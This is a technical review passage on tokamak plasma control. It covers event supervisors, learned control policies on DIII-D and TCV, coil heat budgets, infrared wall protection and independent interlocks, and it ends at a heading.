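Vu and colleagues illustrate the scenarios with tearing modes, which break up the magnetic surfaces. The 2/1 mode forms where a field line closes on itself after two turns the long way around the torus and one the short way. This mode can cause a disruption, so the supervisor needs all five reactions to handle it.

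| Reaction level | Scenario | Tasks for a 2/1 tearing mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | Control the plasma pressure, or apply a preset heating power |
| 1 | Recovery | The normal tasks, plus stabilising the mode |
| 2 | Backup | Stabilising the mode, with a new target for pressure or heating |
| 3 | Soft shutdown | A controlled ramp-down |
| 4 | Disruption mitigation | Measures that soften a disruption |

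The 4/3 mode only reduces the number of fusion neutrons, so its reaction level never exceeds 1. If a 2/1 mode reaches medium danger while the 4/3 mode is weak, the supervisor selects the backup scenario. If the 2/1 mode reaches extreme danger, the supervisor selects mitigation regardless of the 4/3 mode's reaction level. Levels 3 and 4 are irreversible, so a false alarm at either level means losing the rest of the shot.

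Two mild events can be dangerous together. A locked mode, an instability that has stopped rotating with the plasma, may rate as a low danger alone but matters much more if the plasma also starts to radiate more power. Vu and colleagues define such a combination as a separate event with its own levels, so the supervisor needs no extra rule for weighing one event against another.

Adding recovery scenarios for combinations of events makes the table longer. With two events, a designer may want three recovery scenarios, one for each event and one for both. If every combination needed its own scenario, five events would need 31 and ten would need 1,023. Where one scenario of each type is enough, the default rule applies the highest reaction level of any event.

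Choosing the scenario separately from allocating actuators avoids conflicts between controllers. For example, TCV might have 1.3 MW of heating available when stabilising a tearing mode needs 0.8 MW and the pressure controller requests 0.9 MW. If stabilisation has priority, the pressure controller receives the remaining 0.5 MW and works within that limit. Without an actuator manager, the two controllers could send incompatible commands to the same heating source.

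### Approaching the density limit on TCV

Vu and colleagues tested the system on the density limit of H-mode, a regime in which the plasma holds its heat unusually well. Adding gas raises the plasma's edge density until confinement deteriorates and the plasma disrupts. Earlier experiments had established an empirical boundary for this limit in terms of confinement quality and normalised edge density. The control system computed the plasma's distance d from this boundary in real time.

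| Distance d | Scenario | Neutral beam heating | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the first threshold | Normal | 0.65 MW | Fast increase |
| Below the first threshold | Normal, with added avoidance tasks | Rises from 0.65 towards 1.3 MW as d shrinks | Slow increase |
| Below the second threshold, set at the boundary itself | Recovery | 1.3 MW | Constant |
| Below the third threshold, beyond the boundary | Soft shutdown | Controlled switch-off | Controlled switch-off |

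A separate event tracked the energy delivered by the neutral beams and would also have triggered a soft shutdown at 95% of the 1.3 MJ limit. Beams at 0.65 MW reach this threshold after 1.9 seconds, and beams at 1.3 MW reach it after 0.95 seconds. The response to high density doubles the beam power, so it uses up the energy limit twice as fast.

In shot 65566, the system raised the heating and reduced the gas flow at the first threshold, then switched to recovery at the second. The plasma disrupted before it reached the third, so the soft shutdown never began. In a preprint of the paper, the group calls this unfortunate. In the final version, the group explains that it had set the third threshold well past the boundary so that the shot would reach a disruption, which the physics programme wanted to study, and that the threshold was not yet well determined.

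The shot shows that the supervisor can change scenario in real time, but gives no evidence that its soft shutdown works. It also shows how much the supervisor depends on thresholds that people choose before the shot. Vu and colleagues planned to use machine learning to look for better thresholds.

### Off-normal response on other tokamaks

On DIII-D, a system called ONFR (off-normal and fault response) does a similar job. *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal and Fault Response System for Robust Tokamak Operation*, an abstract on its first tests, separates faults, meaning hardware failures, from off-normal plasma events. The first priority is to protect the device, and the second is to avoid unnecessary disruption mitigation, because the machine needs time to recover from it.

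Eidietis (2018), in *Implementing a Finite-State Off-Normal & Fault Response (ONFR) System*, reports that ONFR was running on DIII-D, EAST and the South Korean tokamak KSTAR. It uses a finite-state machine, in which the tokamak is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states and events move it between them. This suits cascades, where one event triggers the next. In a demonstration, ONFR safely ended a plasma after a tearing mode locked and hardware faults occurred. Vu and colleagues write that an early stage of this logic could only trigger a shutdown or mitigation, but Eidietis lists recovery from events among ONFR's features.

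Barr (2020) set targets for each layer of disruption prevention on DIII-D. Continuous control should prevent more than 99% of potential disruptions, temporary changes of scenario should handle less than 0.9%, emergency shutdown less than 0.09% and mitigation less than 0.01%. A learned policy used for continuous control would have to meet the most demanding of these targets.

*Event detection and exception handling strategies* describes how the control system of ASDEX Upgrade, a tokamak in Garching, Germany, tries to repair faults where they occur before involving a central supervisor. Local handling limits a fault's effect to a small part of the system, and a central state machine handles exceptions that need several components to act together.

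The current version of the control software runs in one-millisecond cycles, according to Treutterer, Biasizzo and colleagues in *Performance optimisation of tokamak operation in ASDEX Upgrade*. If a measurement fails, the software can substitute one from another source and attach a quality flag to the result. A controller that receives degraded data can switch from fast settings to slower, more robust ones. Heating controllers command virtual actuators, each representing a group of real ones. If one microwave source trips, the actuator manager replaces it with another and reports the available range to the controller, so that the controller can prevent integral windup.

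The central supervisor follows a schedule divided into segments, each with its own targets and conditions for branching to another segment. When the plasma comes too close to the density limit, the schedule branches to a repair segment that reduces the gas and raises the heating for a while. Shot 43359 went through five of these loops. The five recoveries are stronger evidence for supervised recovery than the TCV test, where the plasma disrupted. The loops also save time, because a shot of 8 to 10 seconds takes about 20 minutes of preparation and follow-up.

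ITER, a much larger tokamak now under construction, will depend on such a system more than any present machine does. Its designers have drawn on the ASDEX Upgrade system. In *Strategy to systematically design and deploy the ITER plasma control system*, de Vries, Cinque and De Tommasi (2024) call for an architecture that engineers can reconfigure as the project develops.

| Machine | How an event changes the plan | Sharing of actuators | Status |
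|---|---|---|---|
| TCV | Danger level, reaction level, then a table of scenarios | Optimisation by task priority | Tested in density-limit shots |
| DIII-D | Transitions in a finite-state machine | Priorities among actuators | In operation by October 2018, also on KSTAR and EAST |
| ASDEX Upgrade | Local repair, then branching between segments | Virtual actuators for heating and fuelling | In routine use, with new supervision logic in preparation |
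| ITER | In design | Architecture described in 2025 | Parts tested in simulation |

*System architecture for actuator management in ITER PCS* (Kudlacek, Treutterer and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of ITER's actuator manager. Weldon, Sanchez-Mora and colleagues (2026) simulated ITER's fuelling control with gas valves, frozen pellets, density limits and failing actuators, and report that the system handled the failures effectively. The density-limit schemes from current machines should also transfer to ITER, since *H-Mode density limit disruption avoidance in ASDEX Upgrade, TCV and JET* (2025) concludes that ITER's planned control system can run all of them. ITER's interlock, which is separate from this software, can coordinate an emergency shutdown with the plasma control system so that the plasma loses its energy gradually.

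### Two places for a learned policy

A learned policy can command actuators directly, as on TCV and HL-3, or send targets to conventional control loops that command the actuators. This choice affects what a supervisor can do when the policy fails.

| | Policy commands coils | Policy sends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a decision | Under a millisecond to a few milliseconds | Tens of milliseconds |
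| Limits on coils and beams | In the policy's training and the checks on its commands | Also in the loops below |
| If the policy stops | Another controller must stabilise the plasma at once | The loops can continue with a preset target |

Freezing a target is much less risky than freezing coil voltages, as the HL-3 group did, because the lower-level control loops continue to correct the plasma's position and shape. But a target can't safely stay frozen indefinitely, since a safe heating power can become unsafe as the plasma changes.

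A policy that commands actuators is also hard to combine with an actuator manager. The TCV network depends on 19 coils responding as they did in training. If the manager assigned one of them to another task, the network would have no information about the change unless its inputs included the coil's available range. A conventional controller in ASDEX Upgrade's scheme receives that range by design. For a network, its developers would need to add the range as an input and vary it during training.

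*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, software that hosts several machine-learning controllers on DIII-D. PACMAN belongs to Level 3, the highest of three levels of control. Level 3 algorithms pursue goals such as a target pressure, Level 2 algorithms turn their requests into more specific ones, and Level 1 algorithms compute the hardware commands. A Level 2 algorithm may also reject a request for beam power that exceeds its limits.

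PACMAN checks data and commands at several points:

- If an essential measurement is missing, too old or physically impossible, the controller that depends on it computes no command in that cycle.
- If two controllers request different values for the same actuator, the software sends neither and alerts the operators.
- Before any command leaves, the software limits it to a minimum and maximum, including gas valve voltages, heating powers and the angles of the microwave mirrors.

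Sending no command when two controllers disagree can also cause harm. If the beams deliver 8 MW and the controllers request 6 and 5 MW, neither request takes effect, although both would lower the power. Rothstein and colleagues call the current rule naive, warn that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest a preset ramp-down as a future default. TCV's supervisor would resolve this conflict by passing on the higher-priority request.

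PACMAN is designed for cycles of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and its developers consider it unsuitable for controlling vertical instabilities. Wakatsuki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one of its controllers, which adjusts the neutral beams and microwave heating to control pressure and create zones of better heat insulation inside the plasma. One of the controller's four networks classifies the plasma's state and selects which of the other three computes the heating. The policy therefore does part of a supervisor's work, and an operator cannot change how it makes these choices simply by editing a threshold.

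### Avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed test of a policy that sends targets. The test used plasmas like those expected in ITER, with a low edge safety factor of about 3 and slow rotation. Tearing modes in such plasmas lock to the wall easily and often cause disruptions. It is usually too late to suppress a mode after it appears.

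The policy receives profiles of electron density, electron temperature, ion rotation, safety factor and pressure, each at 33 points between the plasma's centre and edge. It returns the total neutral beam power and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half.

Conventional loops in the plasma control system carry out these requests. One loop computes the coil currents that produce the shape. Another divides the power among eight beams, which inject particles in different directions, so that the total matches the request and the torque stays at or below 1 newton metre. A bad request can still produce an unsuitable plasma, but the network does not directly control any coil or individual beam. In a separate calculation, ITER's coils could produce a scaled version of the shapes without exceeding their limits on electric current.

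Seo and colleagues trained the policy against a neural network that they had fitted to past DIII-D shots. For given profiles and actuator settings, this network predicts the pressure and the tearability 25 milliseconds later. Tearability is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a tearing mode is. The reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β_N is the plasma pressure scaled by the magnetic field, the plasma current and the plasma's size, T is the predicted tearability and k is a threshold. With β_N = 2 and k = 0.5, a tearability of 0.49 earns 2 and a tearability of 0.51 earns −0.01. Nearly all the loss occurs at the threshold, since even a tearability of 1 earns only −0.5. This steep drop makes staying below k more important than raising the pressure.

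The threshold is built into the network's weights, so the group trained separate policies for k = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The main shots went as follows:

| Shot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193266 | Conventional, β_N target of 1.7 | Stable |
| 193273 | Conventional, β_N target of 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | Policy with k = 0.2 | Tearing mode at 5.5 s, then disruption |
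| 193280 | Policy with k = 0.5 | No disruptive instability until the planned end of the flat top |
| 193281 | Policy with k = 0.7 | Same, but tearability stayed near 0.7 after 3.5 s |
| 193282 | Policy plus 1.8 MW of radio-frequency heating | Loss of plasma current control at 3.1 s, later disruption |

Over the whole shot, the policy with k = 0.5 achieved higher pressure than the stable conventional shot and lower tearability than the one that disrupted.

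The most cautious policy, with k = 0.2, failed because its training had left out a limit. Operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in H-mode, and the policy often requested power low enough to hit that minimum. It requested another reduction before the instability in shot 193277, but the beams were already at the minimum. As with voltage limits, a bound that protects one aspect of the plasma can disable a policy that was trained without it.

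In shot 193282, the tearability briefly rose above the threshold when the plasma current fluctuated, and the policy brought it back down. The later disruption was caused by the loss of plasma current, which Seo and colleagues say was not directly connected to the policy.

The evidence for the policy is promising but limited. Before the group applied it, every shot except 193266 disrupted, and afterwards only 193277 and 193282 did. But the earlier shots include some in which a tearing mode appeared before the policy took over, whereas the later shots had all survived to that point. Conditions may also have changed during the session. The reported tearability is weaker evidence than plasma survival because it comes from the same kind of model that supplied the training rewards, so an error in that model could mislead the policy and also go unnoticed in the analysis. When the group varied the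 measured electron density by 10%, the estimated tearability changed by about 20% on average.

A newer controller in PACMAN places the threshold outside the network. A neural network estimates the probability of a tearing mode, and simple rules choose the response. Above 10%, one microwave source turns towards the surface where the 2/1 mode would form, and above 20%, a second source does the same. Operators can change these rules without retraining the network, whereas changing k in the method of Seo and colleagues requires training a new policy.

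### Withdrawing a policy

No published account of the 2025 and 2026 experiments covered here describes a supervisor taking control away from a learned policy during a shot. Rothstein and colleagues describe five PACMAN applications and list four more, but they report no such case. This is weak evidence that no takeover has happened, because groups rarely publish routine faults. PACMAN's input checks can suppress a policy's output in any cycle, but the paper does not report how often they did.

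A supervisor could have helped in shot 193277. The model could forecast the instability about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the beam power was already at its minimum. Neither condition alone requires ending the shot, since the policy may lower the tearability again and the beams may run safely at minimum power. Together they mean that the policy has lost one of its two actuators when an instability is forecast. In Vu and colleagues' scheme, a designer could define this combination as a separate event and assign it a soft shutdown. Three hundred milliseconds is 300 cycles of ASDEX Upgrade's supervisor, although the ramp-down also takes time.

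A policy trained for a different phase should probably not control the shutdown. Barr (2021) reports in *Development and Experimental Qualification of Novel Disruption Prevention Techniques on DIII-D* that emergency shutdowns succeed much more often if the plasma first moves into contact with the wall. In the EAST simulation described earlier, a training run ended if the plasma touched the wall again. A policy trained this way would work against such a shutdown, so the supervisor would have to deactivate the policy.

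A supervisor is too slow to protect against every failure of a policy that commands coils. On TCV's most elongated plasmas, a drift grows tenfold in 1.6 milliseconds. ASDEX Upgrade's supervisor could make one or two decisions in that time, and PACMAN could make none. Such a policy needs a trigger in the fast control loop that can switch controllers by itself and report to the supervisor afterwards.

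Groups can test such switches without waiting for a real fault. In PACMAN's predictor for bursts of heat and particles at the plasma's edge, engineers can replace the network's output with a test signal to check how other parts of the control system react to an alarm. Fenix, a simulator for ASDEX Upgrade, simulates a full shot in less than 15 minutes, including the control system's response to faults. A group could use such a tool to withdraw a policy at many moments of a planned shot and find out when the shutdown fails.

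### Lost sensors

A supervisor can treat the loss of a sensor as an event and respond to it. ASDEX Upgrade's software substitutes another measurement, and PACMAN stops the affected controller. Sorokin and colleagues instead trained a policy to work without some of its sensors, so the system does not need to switch controllers.

Their policy for DIII-D receives signals from 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops. In each simulated run, each of these 114 sensors had a 30% chance of being switched off for the whole run. The network received the sensor's average value instead, with no indication of which readings were missing.

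The group then tested several policies in simulation with 33 sensors disabled, the same ones that were unavailable in the DIII-D sessions, and averaged the results over 120 plasma shapes.

| Training | Mean boundary error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Always with these 33 sensors disabled | 3.4 cm | Most accurate, but suited to one failure pattern |
| Each sensor off with probability 10% | 5.4 cm | Too few losses in training |
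| Each sensor off with probability 30% | 4.1 cm | Chosen for the experiment |
| Each sensor off with probability 50% | 3.9 cm | Lost the X-point configuration for some shapes |

If each sensor is disabled with a probability of 30%, a training run loses 34 sensors on average, which is close to the real pattern of 33. At 10%, it loses about 11 on average and would almost never lose 33. Choosing the probability therefore requires knowing roughly how many sensors will fail.

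The chosen policy becomes less accurate as more sensors are lost. In simulation, its error rose to 8.1 cm when the group left it only 58 randomly selected sensors, compared with 5.7 cm when it had the 58 most influential ones. So the policy tolerates many combinations of missing sensors, but the claim that it works with arbitrary subsets is true only if a substantial loss of accuracy is acceptable.

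The policy controlled the plasma's shape on the real machine in shots 205576 and 205580, with the 33 sensors disabled. The next table compares it with GSevolve, a simulator the group had not used for training.

| Manoeuvre | Boundary error, simulator | Boundary error, DIII-D | X-point error, simulator | X-point error, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205576, steady shape | 4.50 cm | 3.41 cm | 2.76 cm | 6.91 cm |
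| 205580, before the X-point moves | 3.42 cm | 2.58 cm | 2.50 cm | 2.80 cm |
| 205580, after the X-point moves | 3.73 cm | 3.16 cm | 2.63 cm | 4.15 cm |

In the simulator, DIII-D's conventional controller had a smaller boundary error for all three, between 1.87 and 2.73 cm. The policy's advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors, but the experiment tested only one pattern of missing sensors. An inspection identified them before the shot, and the list did not change during it. Sorokin and colleagues leave such changes to future work, so no experiment has yet shown that the policy keeps working when a sensor fails during a shot.

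The method also relies on something outside the network to detect the failure. If a probe breaks but keeps sending a plausible wrong value, no software replaces that value with the average, and the policy responds to the false reading. Training with missing sensors would not prepare a network for biased ones. The large X-point error in shot 205576 may be a mild example of this problem. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic signals contain a systematic offset, which the conventional reconstruction code corrects and the policy does not.

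Measurements of the coil currents and the plasma current were always available in training. The control system would still have to respond if it lost one of them, and a supervisor needs the coil-current measurement to tell whether a coil is near its limit.

A supervisor could compare the network's estimate of the plasma boundary with that of the standard code. The network learned during training to estimate the distance between the actual and desired boundary, and on the two DIII-D shots its reconstructed boundary points lay on average 1.2 to 1.4 cm from the standard code's. A sudden disagreement could indicate a sensor fault or an unfamiliar plasma. The check would not be fully independent, because both estimates use DIII-D's magnetic sensors and a false reading could shift them in the same direction.

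## Heat limits on coils and walls

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to a value at one moment, such as a voltage, a coil current or a plasma position. Heat accumulates, so a coil or a wall tile can overheat even if these values always stay within their limits.

### The heat budget of a coil

A copper coil with resistance R turns a current I into heat at the rate RI². In a short shot, cooling removes little of this heat, so the temperature rise depends on the sum since the start of the shot, which is proportional to

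∫ I² dt

Engineers estimate a coil's heating from I²t, the square of its current integrated over time. Suppose a coil can carry 5 kA for 2 s, so its I²t limit is 50 kA²·s. At 4 kA it accumulates 16 kA²·s every second and reaches the limit after about 3.1 s, although the current never exceeds 5 kA. At 3 kA it reaches the limit after about 5.6 s.

Switching off the power supply does not stop the heating at once, because the current takes time to die away. If it decays with a time constant τ, the coil's inductance divided by its resistance, the decay adds τI²/2 to the sum. The coil protection of NSTX-U, a spherical tokamak in Princeton, therefore compares

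∫ I² dt + τI²/2

with the limit, as Gerhardt, Erickson and colleagues (2015), in *DCPS & Running with Aquapour/CTD-425 Composite between the OH and TF*, explain to the machine's operators. For the 10 mH coil of the earlier examples, with its 20 milliohms, τ is 0.5 s. At 4 kA the decay adds 4 kA²·s, so the supply has to switch off after 2.9 s instead of 3.1 s. At 5 kA, the 2 s shrink to 1.75 s.

Records from PPPL, which operates NSTX-U, relate such budgets to temperature rises on its predecessor, NSTX. The toroidal field coils on NSTX had an I²t trip level of 4.3 billion A²·s. One shot came within 1% of it, and the conductor warmed by about 51 °C. For full operation, the engineers planned to allow 6.5 billion, or 80 °C, but to cap the sum at 5 billion by the end of the steady phase, leaving the remaining 23% for the decay after a trip. To lower the risk of water leaks, they restricted the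 rise to 30 °C, which Neumeyer's *TF Flat Top Time Limitations* converts to 2.64 billion. The rise per unit of I²t is slightly larger at the higher limits because copper's resistance increases as it warms.

Cooling matters more in longer shots. *Polaris* (2026) describes a small stellarator, a device that confines plasma without needing a large plasma current. Water removes all the heat from its copper coils up to a certain current, above which the coils warm. A simple I²t sum would be too strict below that current because it leaves out the heat the water removes.

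On NSTX-U, the coil that drives the plasma current could also be too cold. It is wound around the toroidal field coil, and a filler that should have washed out of the gap between them hardened instead. As the inner coil warms, it lengthens and pulls on the outer one, creating about 1 megapascal of stress for each degree by which it is hotter than the outer coil. For the first year of operation, the protection system therefore required the outer coil to be at least as warm as the inner one, computing both temperatures from the coil currents alone. Gerhardt and colleagues recommended warming the outer coil before the shot by running current through it, using about 15% of its I²t limit. A policy trained to minimize current in the outer coil could have violated the temperature requirement.

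### What a network without memory lacks

The TCV policy is a feedforward network, so its output depends only on the present magnetic signals, coil currents and targets. The table gives four histories of the illustrative coil, each ending at 4 kA.

| History | Budget used | Time left at 4 kA, allowing for the decay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kA for 0.5 s | 8 kA²·s | 2.4 s |
| The same, but the coil was still warm from the last shot | 28 kA²·s | 1.1 s |
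| 5 kA for 1.5 s, then 4 kA | 37.5 kA²·s | 0.5 s |
| 4 kA for 2.5 s | 40 kA²·s | 0.4 s |

If the plasma and its targets are the same in all four cases, the network requests the same voltages. A target that changes during the shot may indirectly indicate the elapsed time, but not the coil's starting temperature.

Training also gave the TCV policy no incentive to limit coil heating. The simulator used by Degrave and colleagues keeps conductor resistance constant, so warming has no effect on the simulated coils. In a one-second episode, even 5 kA would use only half the illustrative heat budget. The group's examples of limits do not include accumulated heat.

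One remedy is to compute each coil's accumulated heat outside the network and give it to the policy as an extra input, like the remaining budget in the constrained methods described earlier. This would add 19 inputs on TCV. The reward would also have to change, because a coil current near its limit can be reduced, but the I²t sum never falls during a shot. A penalty that applies only near the end of the budget comes too late, so the reward should penalize heat as the coil produces it, or penalize accumulated heat that exceeds a planned schedule.

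A recurrent network, which has memory, could in principle add up the heat itself. But a three-second shot at 10 kHz has 30,000 steps, and the group trained its networks on sequences of 64 steps, or 6.4 milliseconds. A recurrent policy would also need the starting temperature. Degrave and colleagues consider such policies for removing steady errors, not for tracking heat, and warn that they may adapt too closely to the simulator.

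An outer limit needs no change to the network. If a coil has used H of its budget B and the shot has a time t left, software can hold the current below

I = √((B − H) / (t + τ/2))

After one second at 5 kA, with two seconds to go, the limit is 3.3 kA. This limit is easy to compute, but like any bound left out of training, it could disable the policy just when the plasma needs the current.

Conventional operation mostly avoids overheating the coils by planning. A PPPL memo on the NSTX field coils starts from the permitted temperature, allows for the heating that occurs as the current decays from its peak, and then calculates how long the steady phase may last at each field. This works because the current is known before the shot, whereas a learned policy chooses its own currents. The TCV policy, for example, drives the plasma current with a varying mixture of ohmic and other coils, which conventional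 designs usually fix in advance. Before a longer shot, a group could simulate the trained policy over a range of plasmas and add up I²t for every coil.

### How heat reaches a tile

Heat that leaks across a plasma's boundary flows mainly along the magnetic field lines just outside it, which end on solid surfaces. If the plasma touches the wall, the heat lands at the point of contact. If the plasma has an X-point, most of the heat lands on narrow bands of the divertor called strike points.

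The layer that carries the heat is thin. *WEST advanced wall protection achievements toward long pulse operation* (Mitteau, Aumeunier et al., 2026) uses a decay length of 7.5 mm for WEST, a French tokamak with water-cooled tungsten components. The decay length is the distance, measured at the plasma's outer edge, over which the heat flow falls by a factor of 2.7. With a simple exponential decay, 13.5% of the peak remains 1.5 cm outside the boundary and 1.8% remains at 3 cm, so halving a 3 cm gap would raise the heat at the wall about sevenfold.

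For the divertor, WEST's control system estimates the heat flux in real time from

q = (4/3) · 2 · P / (4πRλ) · (B/B_z) · sin α

P is the power that leaves the plasma other than by radiation, R is the radius of the strike point, λ is the decay length, B/B_z is the ratio of the total field to the vertical field at the plasma's outer edge, and α is the angle at which field lines meet the tile. The factor 4/3 accounts for the uneven split between the inner and outer divertor, and the factor 2 accounts for ripple in the toroidal field. A magnetic controller affects the heat flux without changing P, because it determines the position of the strike point and the angle α. Increasing α from 2 to 4 degrees doubles the flux.

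The computed heat flux can differ from measurements by a factor of two in either direction, so a computed 5 MW/m² could actually be 10 MW/m², WEST's limit for the divertor. In WEST's record shot of 1,337 seconds, the computed flux was about 2 MW/m², so even double that would have been below the limit.

A surface's heat limit depends on how it loses heat. A water-cooled tile reaches a steady temperature, so its limit is mainly on the flux. A thick uncooled tile keeps warming, roughly in proportion to the flux times the square root of time, so doubling the flux brings it to the same temperature in a quarter of the time. Some parts have a limit on total energy, much like a coil's. WEST's vessel bellows may absorb at most 2.1 MJ/m², which would allow an average of only 1.6 kW/m² in a shot as long as the record.

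Neighbouring parts can also have very different heat limits. *Observation of thermal events on the plasma facing components of Wendelstein 7-X* (2019) gives limits of 10 MW/m² for the water-cooled divertor of a large German stellarator, 0.5 MW/m² for its graphite baffles and heat shields, and 0.2 MW/m² for its steel wall panels. A small movement of the plasma can therefore be more dangerous than a large increase in power.

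### The boundary shift in DIII-D shot 201382

In this shot, the plasma's outer boundary moved towards the wall while its centre stayed on target, partly because of how the controller was trained. Subbotin and colleagues started each simulated run with a plasma at a random temperature, heated it only by its own current, and let it cool. The real plasma had a higher pressure than the simulated ones. Pressure pushes the plasma ring outwards, and the coils' magnetic field has to hold it back. With total coil currents 15% lower than in the reference, the plasma expanded.

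The reward measured the mean distance of the boundary from its target, the position of the centre, and the position of the X-point. It did not treat errors towards the wall differently from errors in other directions, so a boundary 3 cm too far out scored the same as one 3 cm too far in. Because the boundary error was an average, a 6 cm bulge over a quarter of the boundary and a 1.5 cm error all the way round both scored 0.73 out of 1. A simulated run ended only if the shape was more than 16 cm off.

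The policy's output range limited the voltage each chopper could pass on, and its inputs included the coil currents. Subbotin and colleagues describe no limit on the gap to the wall, tile temperature or accumulated coil heat, either in training or in the software that ran the policy. DIII-D's own protection presumably remained active. They report neither tile temperatures nor damage, so the shot shows how a heat limit could be reached but not that one was exceeded. The run also lasted three times as long as the longest training episode, which triples a coil's I²t at constant current.

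The limits on coil heat and wall heat can conflict here. Reducing every coil current by 15% cuts coil heat by 28%, so a penalty on coil heat alone would push the policy towards the lower currents that let the plasma expand.

A later set of policies was trained on plasmas whose pressure stayed constant during each run but varied widely between runs, which removed the probable cause of the shift. These policies held the boundary within about 1.5 cm of the target on average, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the centre or X-point. However, the reward still did not include the gap between the plasma and the wall. The typical error in the X-point's height was 4 cm, which matters for the divertor because the strike points move with the X-point.

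### Infrared protection on WEST and other machines

Infrared cameras can detect an overheating surface independently of the magnetic controller. JET and ASDEX Upgrade developed camera-based protection, and Wendelstein 7-X commissioned ten cameras for this purpose, running at 100 frames per second, during a campaign that ended in 2018. The most detailed account of how the measured temperature is used to control the plasma comes from WEST.

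Mitteau, Belafdil and colleagues (2021), in *WEST operation with real time feed back control*, describe the 2019 version. Software reads the highest temperature in each of several marked regions 50 times a second. Each region has an alarm temperature and a maximum, and between the two the control system cuts heating power in proportion to the rise above the alarm temperature. For the steel pipes of the upper divertor, the two temperatures are 235 and 275 °C, so the system removes 15% of the power at 241 °C, half at 255 °C and all of it at 275 °C. A table determines which heaters the system reduces. When an antenna overheats, the system cuts that antenna's power, but when the limiters beside an antenna overheat, it cuts power from all heating systems.

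In one 20-second shot, the pipes entered this band three times. The first time, cutting the power by up to 20% was enough to cool them, because the stray electrons that heat the pipes fell by more than the power did. Once the pipes cooled, full power returned and the shot continued.

Over 443 shots, the system intervened 63 times and kept the component below its maximum temperature 61 times. One failure was a false alarm caused by a hot flake of tungsten drifting through the camera's view. In the other, the pipes heated from the alarm level to the maximum in 60 milliseconds, or three camera frames. The heating power could not fall that fast, so only a quicker actuator or an earlier warning would have helped.

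A camera measures radiation, and converting that to temperature requires the surface's emissivity, which varies with the surface's condition. A WEST tile that appears to be at 454 °C is at 508 °C if its emissivity is 0.7, 675 °C if it is 0.3, and 1,026 °C if it is 0.1. In 2019 the group assumed low emissivities when it set the limits, so that an error would usually trigger the protection too early.

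The 2024 and 2025 campaigns added heat-flux estimates and image-recognition networks to the temperature bands. Heating control acted in 15.6% of shots. A hard-wired connection now starts a controlled shutdown above the maximum temperature. It ended one of 1,389 shots, after the feedback had failed. In the record shot, the upper divertor pipes heated into the band early and then cooled. Mitteau and colleagues write that they cannot prove that the protection made the record possible. They also warn that cutting power after a false alarm may set off instabilities that shorten the shot.

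### Connecting a wall signal to a magnetic controller

None of the learned magnetic controllers on TCV, DIII-D, HL-3 and EAST described above receives a wall temperature or a heat flux, and no published experiment with them reports changing the network's targets in response to a wall signal. Degrave and colleagues note that cameras were not available in real time on TCV. *Infrared Thermography in the Tokamak à Configuration Variable* (Zurita and Reimerdes, 2026) describes three infrared systems there that measure tile heating. A major source of uncertainty in these measurements is infrared light from the plasma itself, which a controller could treat as heat from a tile.

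On WEST, a neural network detects electric arcs on a heating antenna in infrared images and triggers a cut in that antenna's power, with a delay of 20 milliseconds. It found all 11 arcs in a validation set, but that sample is small enough that the network could still miss up to 24% of arcs. Mitteau and colleagues set its threshold to limit false alarms. A more general detector of hot spots found only 68% of the events in its test set.

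WEST's 2021 account describes magnetic control as a technically possible response to a hot wall, but the group had not investigated it. The cameras there deliver a frame every 20 milliseconds, and the TCV policy would run 200 control cycles in that time, so a wall signal suits the supervisor better than the network. If a tile warms, the supervisor could move the boundary target inwards or shift the strike point. The TCV policy accepts targets that change during a shot, so the new target would only need to lie within the range it was trained on. The 2024 and 2025 DIII-D policies were each trained to hold one shape, so they have no input for a new target.

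A designer could also account for heat only during training. Degrave and colleagues propose rewarding the controller for spreading heat over a larger area of the divertor. The simulator would compute this reward, so the machine would need no extra sensor. The trained policy might choose plasma shapes that heat the divertor less, but it could not respond to a loose tile or an unexpected hot spot.

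Until someone makes that connection, cutting the heating power remains the main response to a hot wall, and it may also help a learned magnetic controller. On DIII-D, the policy trained with only brief heating made larger errors, which disappeared once the beams switched off. In shot 201382, less heating would probably have let the plasma boundary move back from the wall.

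## Interlocks that do not depend on the controller

When the camera-based feedback failed during one shot on WEST, a hard-wired interlock ended the shot. Interlocks are the outermost layer of protection. Most of the layers in earlier sections share something with the learned policy, such as a sensor, a computer or a model of the plasma. Engineers design an independent interlock to share as little with the policy as possible.

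### What makes an interlock independent

An independent interlock has its own sensors, so one false reading cannot affect both the controller and the interlock. It also has its own logic. Schmidt advises against relying on complex software, an operating system or the general computer network for critical protection. The interlock's rule should be simple enough to test completely, for example "stop if the coil current exceeds 12.5 kA".

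A loss of power or signal must lead to a safe state. According to *Machine Protection* (2016), the LHC runs only while an active signal is present, and the protection system treats a missing signal as a request to remove the beam. Unplugging the cable that triggers the removal must therefore also remove the beam. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the failure this rule prevents, in which a protection function breaks without being reported and the machine is still allowed to run until a second fault exposes the first.

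The controller must have no way to override the interlock. At the LHC, every critical setting, such as a beam-loss threshold, carries a digital signature that only authorised experts can generate. The computers near the equipment reject any unsigned setting (Wenninger, 2016, *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*).

People need to disable some interlocks during commissioning. The LHC allows this only while the beam is too weak to damage equipment, which a separate system checks using the beam's energy and intensity. At 450 GeV, where protons enter the ring, the limit is 5 × 10¹¹ protons. The limit falls with energy E as E^(−1.7), so at 6.8 TeV it is about 5 × 10⁹, less than a twentieth of one ordinary bunch. Experts can relax the formula for certain tests. The Injector 2 group trained its policy at low beam current, also to reduce the risk of damage.

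The LHC also has a software interlock that combines data from around 2,500 devices and settings in more than 5,000 tests. Engineers can add a test quickly when a new problem appears, but the system takes seconds to react. Software checks like those in the Injector 2 campaign have the same strengths and weaknesses, and neither replaces hardware interlocks.

### One beam loss at the LHC, step by step

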